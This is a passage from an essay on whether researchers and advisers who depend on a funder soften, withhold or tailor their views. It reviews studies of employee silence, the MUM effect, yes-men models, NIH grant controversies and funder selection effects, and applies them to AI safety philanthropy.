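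People can hold these beliefs without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, wrote that reluctance is sometimes felt "as a sense of inappropriateness". A grantee may sincerely deny being afraid of her funder and still feel that an objection to its strategy would be out of place on a call about her progress. A survey that asked only about fear would not detect her reluctance.

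Rumours are poor evidence of retaliation. Morrison and Milliken describe an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues conclude that the dissent was the reason, and the story spreads until many people believe that the company punishes critics. Grant renewals can easily start similar rumours. If a group loses its renewal four months after its director published a critical essay, the other grantees know about the essay and the lost grant but not the funder's reasons, which may have been weak results.

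Researchers disagree about whether people form these beliefs at work or bring them from elsewhere. Knoll and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations and found that members of the same team or organisation tended to share them. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) found no such clustering by team in four organisations and concluded that the workplace had little effect. Knoll and colleagues compared many more organisations but could not follow the beliefs over time. If the workplace does shape these beliefs, one bad story about a funder could make a whole field more cautious, and a funder's good conduct could slowly reduce that caution. If it has little effect, many grantees were cautious before they met the funder, and its conduct will matter less.

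The wider literature supports the distinction between fear and futility. Knoll and colleagues conclude from studies and reviews published up to 2017 that people stay silent mainly because they feel vulnerable or think that speaking is useless. In a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that feeling powerless was also an important cause of silence (summarised in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*). According to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*, this feeling had much less effect on employees who thought that their supervisor was open to suggestions. Inviting criticism could therefore help a funder even if its grantees remain dependent. But Knoll and colleagues also cite cases in which employees had every opportunity to speak and still thought it useless or were too afraid.

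### Bad news without a threat

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when the recipient has no power over them. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser gave participants a message containing good or bad news for someone called Glen. They designed the experiment to exclude other reasons for silence, such as an existing relationship with the recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger (The Decision Lab, *The MUM Effect*). Participants were more likely to pass the message on if they expected the news to please Glen (Vaswani, 2014), and all but one delivered it after he prompted them.

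In a 1979 field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, experimenters "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The finders were anonymous and would never meet the recipient. When the message was important, finders in every city but Madrid still forwarded good news more often than bad.

Concern for the recipient may explain part of this reluctance. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment with 309 people, who were most reluctant to share news when it was bad, whether the recipient contacted them in person, by text message or by email. A private fear of distressing the recipient fit the results better than a wish to make a good impression. In a 2008 dissertation, Dibble had 165 participants report a good or bad test score to a close friend or a stranger. Those with bad news waited longer before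 speaking, and closeness made no difference. A grantee might therefore spare her programme officer's feelings whether or not she knows him well, even if her group had ten other funders.

Soft feedback from grantees is not enough to show that they fear for their money, so a useful test of premise 2 compares people who depend on the recipient of the feedback with people who do not. *A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News* (Uysal and Öner-Özkan, 2007) reports such a comparison among 275 university students, who read a scenario and said how likely they were to pass on some news. Students who depended more on the recipient in the scenario were less likely to pass on bad news and more likely to pass on good news. Ingratiation, measured partly by wanting to seem likeable and expecting gratitude, helped to explain the difference.

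This is close to a direct test of premise 2, but the evidence is thin. A second study, with 74 participants, again found that people preferred to pass on good news. It found no effect of dependence, but with so few people it could easily have missed one. The students also reported only what they would do in an imagined situation, with no real money or job at stake. The effect could be weaker among experts, who regard frank criticism as part of their work, or stronger among directors whose staff would lose their salaries.

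### The yes-men model

An expert may also have a reason to agree with her funder when she fears no punishment and does not mind giving bad news. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform when firms reward them on a supervisor's subjective judgement. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*. Applied to a programme officer and an outside expert, it works like this:

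1. The officer wants to know something, such as how promising a project is, and asks the expert to find out.
2. The harder she works, the more accurate her estimate will be, but he cannot see how hard she works.
3. He may never learn the right answer, so he can check her estimate only against his own rough impression.
4. He therefore rewards her for coming close to that impression. This encourages careful work, because his impression and a careful estimate should both lie near the truth.
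5. But she can also come close by finding out what he thinks, which earns her the reward and tells him nothing new.

In a simplified example, suppose that Orla would score a project at 40 out of 100, while the officer would score it at 70. He consults advisers less often the further their scores are from his own, and the harm to Orla grows with the square of that distance. If she knows nothing about his score, her best guess at it is her own estimate, so she reports 40. Then a colleague tells her that the officer's score is 70, and she thinks it equally likely that the colleague is right or has no idea. Her best guess at his score becomes 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55, and reporting 55 minimises her expected loss. If she were certain that the colleague was right, she would report 70.

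The officer would then think that an independent expert had confirmed his view, although her real estimate was 30 points lower. He cannot easily correct for this, because a score of 55 could come from an expert who believes 40 and has heard a rumour, or from one who believes 55 and has heard nothing.

Hanson also describes a version in which the boss compares several workers' estimates with one another. Research funders do something similar if they think less of reviewers whose scores differ from the rest of the panel. Each reviewer then has a reason to guess the common opinion and move towards it, so a panel of five could agree closely without making five independent judgements.

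His main objection to the model is that bosses in it have a strong reason to hide their opinions until the work is done, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests they do this because their own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. A programme officer who needs senior approval for a grant could want supportive reviews for the same reason. Funders also have a better reason than bosses to make their opinions public, since applicants need to know what a funder is looking for, but experts can then see which answer will match the funder's opinion.

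Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. A funder could do the same by paying advisers a fixed fee and ignoring their answers when deciding whether to consult them again. Advisers would then have no reason to match the funder's view, but they would also have no reward for working hard on the estimate.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, replied that markets limit the problem because companies full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments face no such automatic correction. Foundations resemble governments in that they don't lose customers when they take bad advice. Their donors could give elsewhere, but they may have to rely on the foundation's own staff and advisers to learn that the advice was bad.

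Advisers who want a funder to spend its money on something have another reason to shade their advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows the merits of several projects and shares the decision-maker's preferences among them, but places no value on rejecting them all. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to the decision-maker, the adviser leans towards projects that look good to the decision-maker, even if both would be better off with another one. Someone who wants a foundation's money to stay in AI safety could likewise recommend the project the foundation is most likely to approve, even if she isn't seeking a grant herself.

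Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, tested whether workers conform to a manager's opinions, using 500 students in Lyon. The students first rated a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and an amnesty for illegal immigrants on a scale from 1 to 100. In each round, three workers learned their manager's rating of one of these items, answered quiz questions, and could revise their own rating before the manager saw it. The manager then gave one worker ten points and the other two five points each, a difference worth about 28 euro cents. In a comparison treatment, the ten points went to a worker at random.

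| When the worker's rating had differed from the manager's | Manager set the pay | Chance set the pay |
|---|---|---|
| Worker moved closer | 56.6% | 31.6% |
| Worker did not move | 37.2% | 60.0% |
| Worker moved away | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Worker matched the manager exactly | 11.2% | 4.6% |

Giving the manager power over a few cents made workers 25 percentage points more likely to move their ratings closer to the manager's. But they did so in nearly a third of cases even when the manager could do nothing for them, so removing the reward would leave much of the conformity in place. Workers who felt strongly about their original rating moved less, which suggests that an experiment on tastes in reggae exaggerates how much experts would shift their considered views. An expert who is unsure whether a risk is 1% or 5% may behave more like the students.

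The workers were right to expect a reward for agreeing. Many managers paid mainly for quiz performance, but they also favoured workers who agreed with them, although the opinions had nothing to do with the quiz. When Robin and colleagues tied the managers' own pay to their workers' scores, the managers gave more weight to performance but still somewhat favoured agreement. Charging workers a point to change their rating did discourage them from doing so.

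### Where grantees differ from employees

After the money arrives, grantees typically see their funder once every six months, far less often than employees see their boss. This gives them more freedom in their daily work and fewer chances to annoy a programme officer, but also fewer chances to learn how the officer takes criticism. Each conversation may also count for more when the officer decides on a renewal.

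Most employees keep their jobs unless their employer acts, but a grant ends unless the funder renews it. A grant officer who became slightly less enthusiastic about a critic could therefore harm her just by not renewing her grant. She could not tell whether her criticism had led to the decision, and the officer might not know either.

Some grantees have tenure, which protects their salaries but may not make them candid. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, asked professors how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about ten controversial claims, mostly about sex, gender and race. Of the 4,603 they invited, 470 answered at least some questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, average reluctance was 40.0 among tenured professors and 40.6 among the others. Tenure protects against dismissal, but professors put that risk at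 only 18, compared with 64 for attacks on social media and 55 for ostracism by peers.

Those claims are more controversial than most criticism of a foundation, and the survey did not cover funders. The result still weakens the assumption that a secure salary is enough to make experts speak freely. A tenured professor who says that a foundation backs the wrong research agenda does not risk her job, but she may offend colleagues whose work the foundation funds.

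Advice meant to protect researchers can also make them more cautious. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) notes that mentors, department chairs and peers sometimes warn researchers that a project could damage their careers, and may do so out of kindness. Directors of small groups have a similar motive. When Orla keeps a criticism to herself, she may be trying to protect the people whose salaries the foundation pays.

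Dissent can also bring rewards that few employees could expect. Researchers gain standing by finding mistakes in accepted views, and a well-argued attack on a major funder's strategy might attract job offers or other donors. If that standing were worth $20,000 to the critic who gets 70% of her budget from one funder, her private benefit would rise to $25,000. That is more than her expected cost of $21,000, so she would speak. But she gains standing only from criticism that other people see and admire, so a private complaint about slow payments would earn her none.

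An expert may also distort her answer to improve her reputation. In Kim and Ryu's model in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, a person may defy a superior's instruction to look able when only she knows how good her information is. An expert with that motive might tell Orla's programme officer that the project deserves 20 when she believes it deserves 40.

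## What researchers change to keep their funding

Premise 3 is that some dependent experts withhold or soften their views, or tailor their work, because they fear the consequences of candour. The evidence so far has come mostly from employees and students. Researchers' behaviour is easier to measure in government-funded science, where surveys, grant abstracts and published papers show how researchers responded to sudden threats to grants.

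Those traces can have different causes. Suppose a report by Orla's group omits a test on which a well-known AI model behaves badly. If the foundation told her to leave the test out, it suppressed the result. If she left it out because she feared the foundation's reaction, she censored herself. If she never ran the test because she thought the foundation preferred other work, she tailored her research. Readers would see the same report in all three cases, but only the last two, where Orla made the decision herself, would support premise 3. Suppression makes the fears in premise 2 more reasonable, because it shows what funders do.

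### Results that funders tried to suppress

McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, asked researchers about suppression. They contacted researchers from 208 trials of programmes meant to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking or drug use. All the trials had appeared in Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. Researchers from 104 trials responded, and 98 answered questions about seven things a funder might have done, such as delaying publication until after an election, asking for different conclusions or trying to discredit a member of the team. Eighteen of the 98 (18%) reported at least one. The most common, which nine reported, was reluctance to publish results that the funder considered unfavourable.

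Half of the authors did not respond, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9%, if none of them had experienced suppression, to 59%, if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues believe that 18% is too low, partly because they started from published trials and so missed any that a funder had stopped from being published at all.

No author whose money came only from philanthropy or only from industry reported any suppression. The rate was 28% for trials with money from government bodies that do more than fund research, such as health departments, and 19% for those with money from specialised research agencies. But judging from these percentages, no more than about 30 trials had philanthropic, industrial or mixed funding. If 15 of them were philanthropic, the true rate for that group could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence, even with no reports of suppression.

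Funders that run programmes or advise on policy have a stake in the results, since a trial may show that their own programme does not work. Some also have the legal means to interfere. In Australia, many government funding agreements require researchers to get the funder's approval before they publish. A foundation has a similar stake when it pays a grantee to evaluate a strategy it has publicly backed, but it can block publication only if the grant agreement allows it or the grantee gives in.

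### Grants under attack in Congress

Researchers may change their work even when the funder defends it. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a member of Congress, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. His proposal failed by two votes. That October, a congressional staff member meant to send the NIH a list of ten grants but sent one naming more than 250, held by 157 researchers. A conservative lobbying group later said it had written the longer list. The NIH reviewed all the grants, defended them and withdrew none.

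For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of these researchers and then sent a survey to all 162 whose grants had come under attack. Of the 82 who answered, 51% had removed "red flag" words, such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and abstracts of later NIH applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". About a quarter (24%) had changed the research itself. Seven per cent had reframed studies, in one case by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences, and 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four respondents had changed jobs or countries.

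Kempner calls all of these changes self-censorship, but uses the term only for responses to political controversy, because every applicant shapes research to suit funders. By the definitions used here, most of it is tailoring. Many of the researchers continued the same studies under a different description and saw the new wording as cosmetic. Although 55% of the researchers agreed that the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, only 34% thought that their own chances had fallen. Kempner attributes the gap to their belief that careful wording would keep them funded.

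Nearly half of the researchers did not answer. The share who removed words would be 26% if none of the nonrespondents had done so, and 75% if all of them had. Kempner also had no comparison group of researchers who had not been attacked, and did not ask people why they had changed their work until about three years later. Some of them might have dropped the same studies without the attack.

These researchers had few alternatives to NIH funding. A quarter said the controversy had made them more likely to seek money elsewhere, but 74 of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again. In interviews, they said that only federal grants could support projects as large as theirs. Large AI safety organisations such as Redwood and Epoch also have difficulty finding other funders that can support work on their scale.

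The line between tailoring and suppression was not always clear. Researchers said that NIH project officers often recommended deleting risky words, and a few said the officers' advice sometimes amounted to "doing a different project". An officer may give such advice to protect the applicant, who may be grateful for it, but the research has still been changed by an employee of the funder.

Some people responded with defiance. Ten per cent said they felt pride when they learned they were on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several became more determined to finish their studies, but they too adjusted what they wrote to the NIH. Kempner found no sign that the cautious and the defiant differed in tenure or seniority, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. This fits the survey of psychology professors, in which tenure made almost no difference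 to reluctance.

### Grant abstracts since 2025

In March 2025 the NIH issued staff guidance instructing programme officials to review awards for content about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). If an award did not support DEI activities but contained language related to them, officials were to request a new version without that language. A federal court vacated the directives in June.

BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25 since 2024* (2025) describes a study in which the rate of diversity-related words in NIH grant abstracts fell by a quarter between January 2024 and June 2025. New grants on different subjects could have caused some of that fall, so the researchers also compared the abstracts of 1,967 grants with the same grants' abstracts from the year before. According to Medthority (2025), words reflecting diversity disappeared from these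 abstracts at ten times the rate of other words.

Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 5,461 continuing awards whose 2024 summaries contained at least one of 235 terms that the NIH later reportedly used to screen applications. In 2025, 39.7% of the summaries contained none of the terms. A year earlier, only 4 of 5,242 such summaries (0.08%) had lost all of theirs. In 2025, 27.8% of the summaries lost every term when the NIH issued the next year's money on time, compared with 54.6% when it was more than 90 days late.

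Xie and colleagues could not observe who made the edits. Some researchers may have deleted words before anyone asked, and others because an official told them to. The figures count both kinds of deletion, so they are better evidence of the funder's power than of researchers' caution.

Researchers may have added some of the deleted words to suit earlier expectations. The share of new awards with at least one of the terms rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024, and it also rose among the same lead researchers. Xie and colleagues think much of this vocabulary reflects when someone wrote a proposal more than what kind of research it describes. If they are right, a researcher may have added "underrepresented" in 2020 and removed it in 2025 without changing her project or her opinion of it.

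The edits also distorted the NIH's information about its own grants. The agency uses software that reads award texts to count its spending on each subject. Among continuing projects in its minority health research category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population, although the NIH was still funding them. The research may have changed in some cases, since reviewers who compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects found that 49 had recast their aims concerning the population. A foundation could make a similar mistake if it read its grantees' proposals to learn which problems they considered important, because the proposals would partly reflect the foundation's own preferences.

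In December 2025 the NIH introduced a text-analysis tool to screen for particular words. In Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* (2026), an unnamed NIH programme director said staff had received no list of these words. If the tool flagged "diverse perspectives", an official would have to justify the phrase or the grantee would have to change it to something like "various perspectives". An NIH spokesperson replied that the agency relied on longstanding review processes and considered scientific merit, public health priorities, available money and federal requirements. Because the list is secret, researchers cannot tell which words are safe, and so have a reason to delete more than the funder wants.

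### Surveys of researchers' own decisions

In 2026, Welch and Johnson, in *Self-censorship, more stress, tougher recruiting*, reported survey answers from 280 researchers at 131 US universities about what they had done since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers. Over half had reviewed or adjusted key words in proposals (55%, according to SciOPS, the Arizona State University panel from which the respondents came). Almost half had reframed research topics, and more than a third had abandoned plans for at least one topic.

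Forty-three percent had also warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public. This is the survey's closest measure of self-censorship, although it covers advice to others rather than the respondents' own silence.

With 280 respondents, the 55% has a margin of sampling error of about six percentage points, and "reviewed or adjusted" may include people who checked their key words but did not change them. The figure is close to Kempner's 51%, even though the NIH defended the researchers in her study, while in 2025 it and the National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants. The similar percentages do not show that the two threats had similar effects, because everyone in Kempner's survey had been the target of a public attack, whereas Welch and Johnson sampled scientists in general.

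A larger survey produced lower numbers on a narrower question. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports that 20% of 4,003 researchers had avoided certain topics because of state laws or policies. The figure was 29% in states that restrict how universities teach subjects such as race and gender. Only about 3% of the people invited took part, so the results could be substantially biased. State laws also threaten researchers in a different way than a displeased funder does.

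### Economics papers and the flagged words

Surveys also depend on what people will admit. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) instead examines papers that the US government had no power to edit. In early 2025, news organisations published lists of words that federal agencies were reportedly screening for, including "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". Economists usually post working papers before a journal reviews them, so changes in their writing show up within months.

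The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. With invented numbers, suppose that in 2024 a flagged word appeared in 15% of papers from universities that relied heavily on federal money and in 14% of papers from other universities. A year later the shares are 12% and 15%. The estimated effect is

(12 − 15) − (15 − 14) = −4 percentage points.

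Subtracting the second group's change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new fashion in economics.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the government had done nothing. Nobody can observe that, but it is more believable because the groups moved together from 2020 to 2024. The assumption could still fail if, for example, the more dependent universities happened in 2025 to lose several economists who study gender. The method also misses any caution that spread equally to both groups. Rohner and colleagues therefore also compared the US papers with British ones, and found no relative fall in papers from the less dependent US universities.

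Economists use many of the flagged words in unrelated senses, such as "equity" for company shares and "bias" for a statistical error. A language model therefore classified whether each use in an abstract concerned gender, race or the environment. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the share of papers with such words fell by 7.5 percentage points more at universities that relied heavily on the NSF than at other US universities. Excluding papers that acknowledged NSF funding hardly changed the estimate (7.3 points, compared with 7.1 in the corresponding full sample), so those papers did not explain the fall.

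A new version in November roughly doubled the number of papers and found a much smaller effect.

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working papers | 14,412 | 28,081 |
| Period | 2020 to 2025 | 2020 to June 2026 |
| More exposed universities | Above-median share of research money from the NSF | Above-median share from all federal agencies |
| US papers in the more exposed group | 1,623 of 10,030 | 7,621 of 15,022 |
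| Relative fall in papers with flagged words | 7.5 points (p = 0.003) | 2.5 points (p = 0.052) |
| The same, comparing authors with their own earlier papers | 4.6 points (p = 0.059) | 1.2 points (p = 0.221) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the policy had no effect. The papers, the measure of exposure and the language model all changed between the versions, so the table does not show why the estimate shrank by two-thirds. The November figure deserves more weight because it covers more papers, a longer period and federal funding as a whole. A closely related calculation in the same version gives 2.7 points (p = 0.025). About 11% of all the papers used a flagged word in one of the three senses, so a fall of 2.5 points is nearly a quarter of the usual share.

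One weakness in this evidence is that the main result depends on how the language model sorted the papers. When Rohner and colleagues counted flagged words in abstracts regardless of their meaning, they found no relative fall. The sorting seems sound, since authors had chosen the subject code for the economics of gender for 35% of the papers the model assigned to gender, compared with 0.3% of other papers. The last row of the table is a more serious problem for premise 3, which is about individuals. When the comparison used each author's own university, fixed before the policy, the fall was so small that it could easily be chance. The fall was clearer among papers with at least half of the team at dependent universities, but authors choose their teams.

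The fall was predicted by the federal share of a university's research money, but not by the amount of federal money. The effect on economists seems to have been smaller at a university with a lot of federal money and plenty of other income than at one with less federal money and little else. This supports measuring dependence by the share of a budget at stake rather than the size of the grant.

Few of these economists could have been protecting a current grant. Only 17.7% of the US papers acknowledged any federal agency, and the fall remained when those papers were excluded. The economists may have been thinking of future grants, or of what their universities wanted. Rohner and colleagues consider pressure from administrators plausible. Publicly documented changes to universities' diversity policies did not account for the fall, but those records would not include private advice to staff.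 An expert can therefore be exposed to pressure from a funder through her employer, even if she has never applied for its money.

It is also unclear how much the economic research itself changed. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, but the estimate for those papers alone could be due to chance. Listed words about the environment became relatively less common at the more dependent US universities, but research on the environment did not. This would fit authors keeping their topic but describing it in different words.

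### From government agencies to foundations

These studies can separate fear from persuasion better than anything comparable in AI safety. The threats arrived suddenly and contained no new evidence about whether the research was worthwhile, so persuasion is unlikely to explain why researchers changed their abstracts. In AI safety, one funder's views and the field's opinions have developed together for a decade, and either could have shaped the other.

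But the percentages probably overstate the effect a foundation would have. The US government made public threats, screened for particular words and cancelled thousands of grants. A foundation that likes some projects more than others is much less frightening. Its grantees have less protection, though, because a private funder can decline to renew a grant for almost any reason, whereas researchers and their universities could challenge the NIH's directives in court.

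Applicants also tailor their writing when nobody threatens them. Wilcox's *Major, Groundbreaking Increase in Hype in Grant Applications* describes a study of 130 promotional adjectives in the abstracts of successful NIH applications. On average, the adjectives were 1,378% more frequent in 2020 than in 1985. The study covered only successful applications, so the NIH may have chosen more boastful proposals, or applicants may have learned to boast simply in the hope of a grant. Similarly, Levine's grantees proposed projects they thought were bad ideas, because staff had praised those projects. Of the behaviours measured here, this kind of tailoring is the most likely to occur at a foundation.

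Tailoring a proposal to a funder doesn't always distort what the funder learns. Funders are entitled to choose subjects, and a researcher who would be equally happy with two projects loses nothing by proposing the one the funder prefers. But the funder is misled if she thinks the other project is better and doesn't say so. If Orla would rather see the money go to security but applies for another testing grant because it's more likely to succeed, the foundation will count her as another expert who shares its priorities.

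None of these studies measured criticism of a funder. The nearest evidence is testimony. For example, IDDP's *Trump’s ‘fear factor’* describes scientists who once welcomed public attention and now avoid it. One prominent health researcher would speak only anonymously, for fear of losing funding. Such accounts show that some researchers keep quiet in public to protect their grants, but not how many do, or whether they would also keep quiet if a programme officer privately asked for their opinion.

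The surveys suggest that researchers make easy changes more often than hard ones. In both Kempner's survey and Welch and Johnson's, more people had altered key words than had given up a topic. Moving an estimate of AI risk from 1% to 5% on a questionnaire is about as easy as replacing a word. But a new word may help to win a grant, while a survey answer usually brings no reward, so the comparison gives reason to expect small distortions in survey answers only if respondents think their funder will see those answers.

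Government pressure may also make foundations more important to researchers. *Academia's Future in the United States* surveyed 837 academics after the 2025 executive orders and found that 58% were considering private funding and 44% were considering self-censorship. The survey used a convenience sample, so neither figure describes academics in general. Private money would give researchers an alternative to the government, but more of them would then depend on foundations for funding they could lose.

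A researcher could test premise 3 in AI safety with Rohner and colleagues' method. If a large foundation suddenly and publicly dropped a line of research, she could compare papers by its most dependent grantees with papers by people who had other money, before and after the announcement. The main obstacle is that the field is small. Rohner and colleagues' estimate of 2.7 points, based on about 15,000 US papers, had a standard error of about 1.2 points. With a tenth as many papers, the standard error would be about 3.8 points, and only a fall of 7.5 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

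## Funding people who already agree

A field's reported opinion can move towards its funder's even if every grantee says exactly what she thinks. This can happen through a selection effect, in which a group's opinion shifts because of who gets hired, funded or retained, while nobody changes or hides a view. Premise 3 attributes the distortion to fear, so selection is a separate reason to think reported agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Studies of self-censorship and tailoring do not measure selection.

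Suppose 200 researchers work on a question and half of them believe a claim. A funder that also believes it supports 60% of the believers and 20% of the doubters. It funds 60 believers and 20 doubters, so 75% of its grantees believe the claim. When the grants end, it renews them at the same rates. That leaves 36 believers and 4 doubters, so 90% of the remaining grantees believe the claim, while the share among all 200 researchers is still 50%.

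Each round multiplies the ratio of believers to doubters by 60/20 = 3, so it goes from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. A much weaker preference also compounds. A funder that backs 55% of believers and 45% of doubters might not notice its preference, but after five rounds 73% of its remaining grantees would be believers.

A real funder would also replace the grantees it dropped. If it keeps 80 grants running and fills the 40 vacancies by applying the same preference as before to newcomers who are evenly divided on the claim, 82.5% of its grantees believe the claim after the first renewal. The share settles at about 86% in later rounds. New applicants limit the effect only if they did not learn their views from people the funder had already chosen.

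### The heart drugs

Newcomers learn from established researchers, and *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) models what happens when a sponsor chooses which of those researchers to fund. Its historical case is drugs for arrhythmias, the irregular heartbeats that precede most heart attacks. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

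Drug companies worked with both Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair their conference on how the US regulator should evaluate the drugs. Winkle later identified a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his old views and his funding, and became influential. By 1986 some researchers without company money were using the quick method too. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

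Morganroth could honestly say that the companies had not changed his mind, since he had recommended the same methods before they hired him. To show that a sponsor can mislead a field in this way without influencing any individual, Holman and Bruner simulated one:

1. Twenty researchers compare two treatments. Giving no drug succeeds 50% of the time and giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time, but the researchers don't know this.
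2. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of the treatment she thinks is better. She then updates her belief from her own results and those of colleagues she is in touch with.
3. Researchers' methods differ, so the drug might appear to succeed 49% of the time in one researcher's trials and 42% of the time in another's.
4. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is.
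5. Occasionally a researcher leaves. A newcomer takes her place and copies the method of someone still in the field, most likely someone who runs many trials.

The last step spreads the company's influence to people it has never paid. Suppose 19 researchers remain after one leaves, and the company funds five of them. If those five run 175 trials each and the others run 75 each, the five make up 26% of the field but run 45% of the trials. The newcomer therefore has a 45% chance of learning a method that makes the drug look better than it is.

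In the simulations, company money made the researchers less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more money reduced the likelihood further. The company had no effect when everyone used the same method, because it could not favor one method over another. Variety of methods usually helps a field catch its mistakes, but here it let the company choose which researchers to fund.

Adding a public funder sometimes made the problem worse. In one version, a public agency supported everyone who ran more than 75 trials. A researcher who could run only 60 on her own would qualify if the company paid for 20 more. The agency then gave more money to the people the company had picked. When the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging applicants, the field became significantly more reliable. A second large funder in AI safety could likewise reinforce Coefficient Giving's choices if it judged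 applicants by how much they had published. Public lists of grants would help it take Coefficient Giving's funding into account.

### Objections to the model

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out, which no real sponsor could. In their own model, the company had to learn whom to fund from researchers' results. It could still push the field towards the wrong conclusion, and did so more easily when methods were more varied. They also doubted that a public agency could tell which work a company had paid for, because researchers' disclosures are unreliable.

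Reviews of drug trials have found that company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent studies do, although the sponsored studies' methods are at least as good by the usual checks. Selecting researchers who already agree with the sponsor would produce this pattern, but so would other practices that those checks can miss, such as comparing a drug with a poor alternative or leaving bad results unpublished.

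In the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the philosophers Hannah Rubin and Dunja Šešelja debate what such models are good for. Rubin uses Holman and Bruner's model as a counterexample to the belief that money distorts science only by corrupting researchers. If that belief is false, ethics training and conflict-of-interest statements are not enough. Šešelja cautions that a simple model can show how something might happen without showing that it does, and that researchers need to check it against data before relying on it. For AI safety, they would have to find out how much a grant adds to a group's output and how closely newcomers follow their mentors.

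A drug company can profit from a drug that doesn't work, whereas a foundation that is wrong about AI risk wastes its own money and so has a reason to find out. But if the foundation still prefers people who share its view, that preference has the same effect whatever its intentions. Mistakes about AI risk may also take longer to discover. The heart drugs lost their reputation because researchers could count deaths in a trial, and many of those who played leading roles in it had company funding. No trial can establish in advance whether AI will cause a catastrophe within twenty years.

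### How people enter AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the field's shared beliefs formed in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that several overlapping groups merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to a summary from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, career advice, web forums, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions sustain the community.

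Each of these practices can persuade people, but it can also select those who already agree. In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranked problems by importance, tractability and neglect and advertised jobs working on them. Students who find its case for AI risk convincing may apply for those jobs, while the rest will probably choose other careers without any funder having to reject them. People who join post research on the forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it. Prizes then reward work on questions that the organisers consider important.

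Ahmed and her colleagues began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and with 80,000 Hours. Ahmed also interviewed people in the field. This approach works well for describing how a community recruits and what its members read. It cannot show how much of their agreement comes from recruitment, because that would require knowing what members believed before they joined and what happened to people who read the same arguments and went elsewhere. It also does not test whether the beliefs are true.

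Ahmed is an open critic who regards much of the concern about AI catastrophe as hype, but she found most of her interviewees very earnest. That fits selection or persuasion better than pretence. She also gives some evidence against strong selection. In Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed says that some computer science professors thought of FTX money as just another grant and used it to take time off teaching, so the fund evidently did not require its grantees to share its outlook.

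### The debate about insularity

Since late 2025, several writers have asked whether AI safety has become too closed to outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings, and warns that "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". Transformer published this criticism even though its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports the field.

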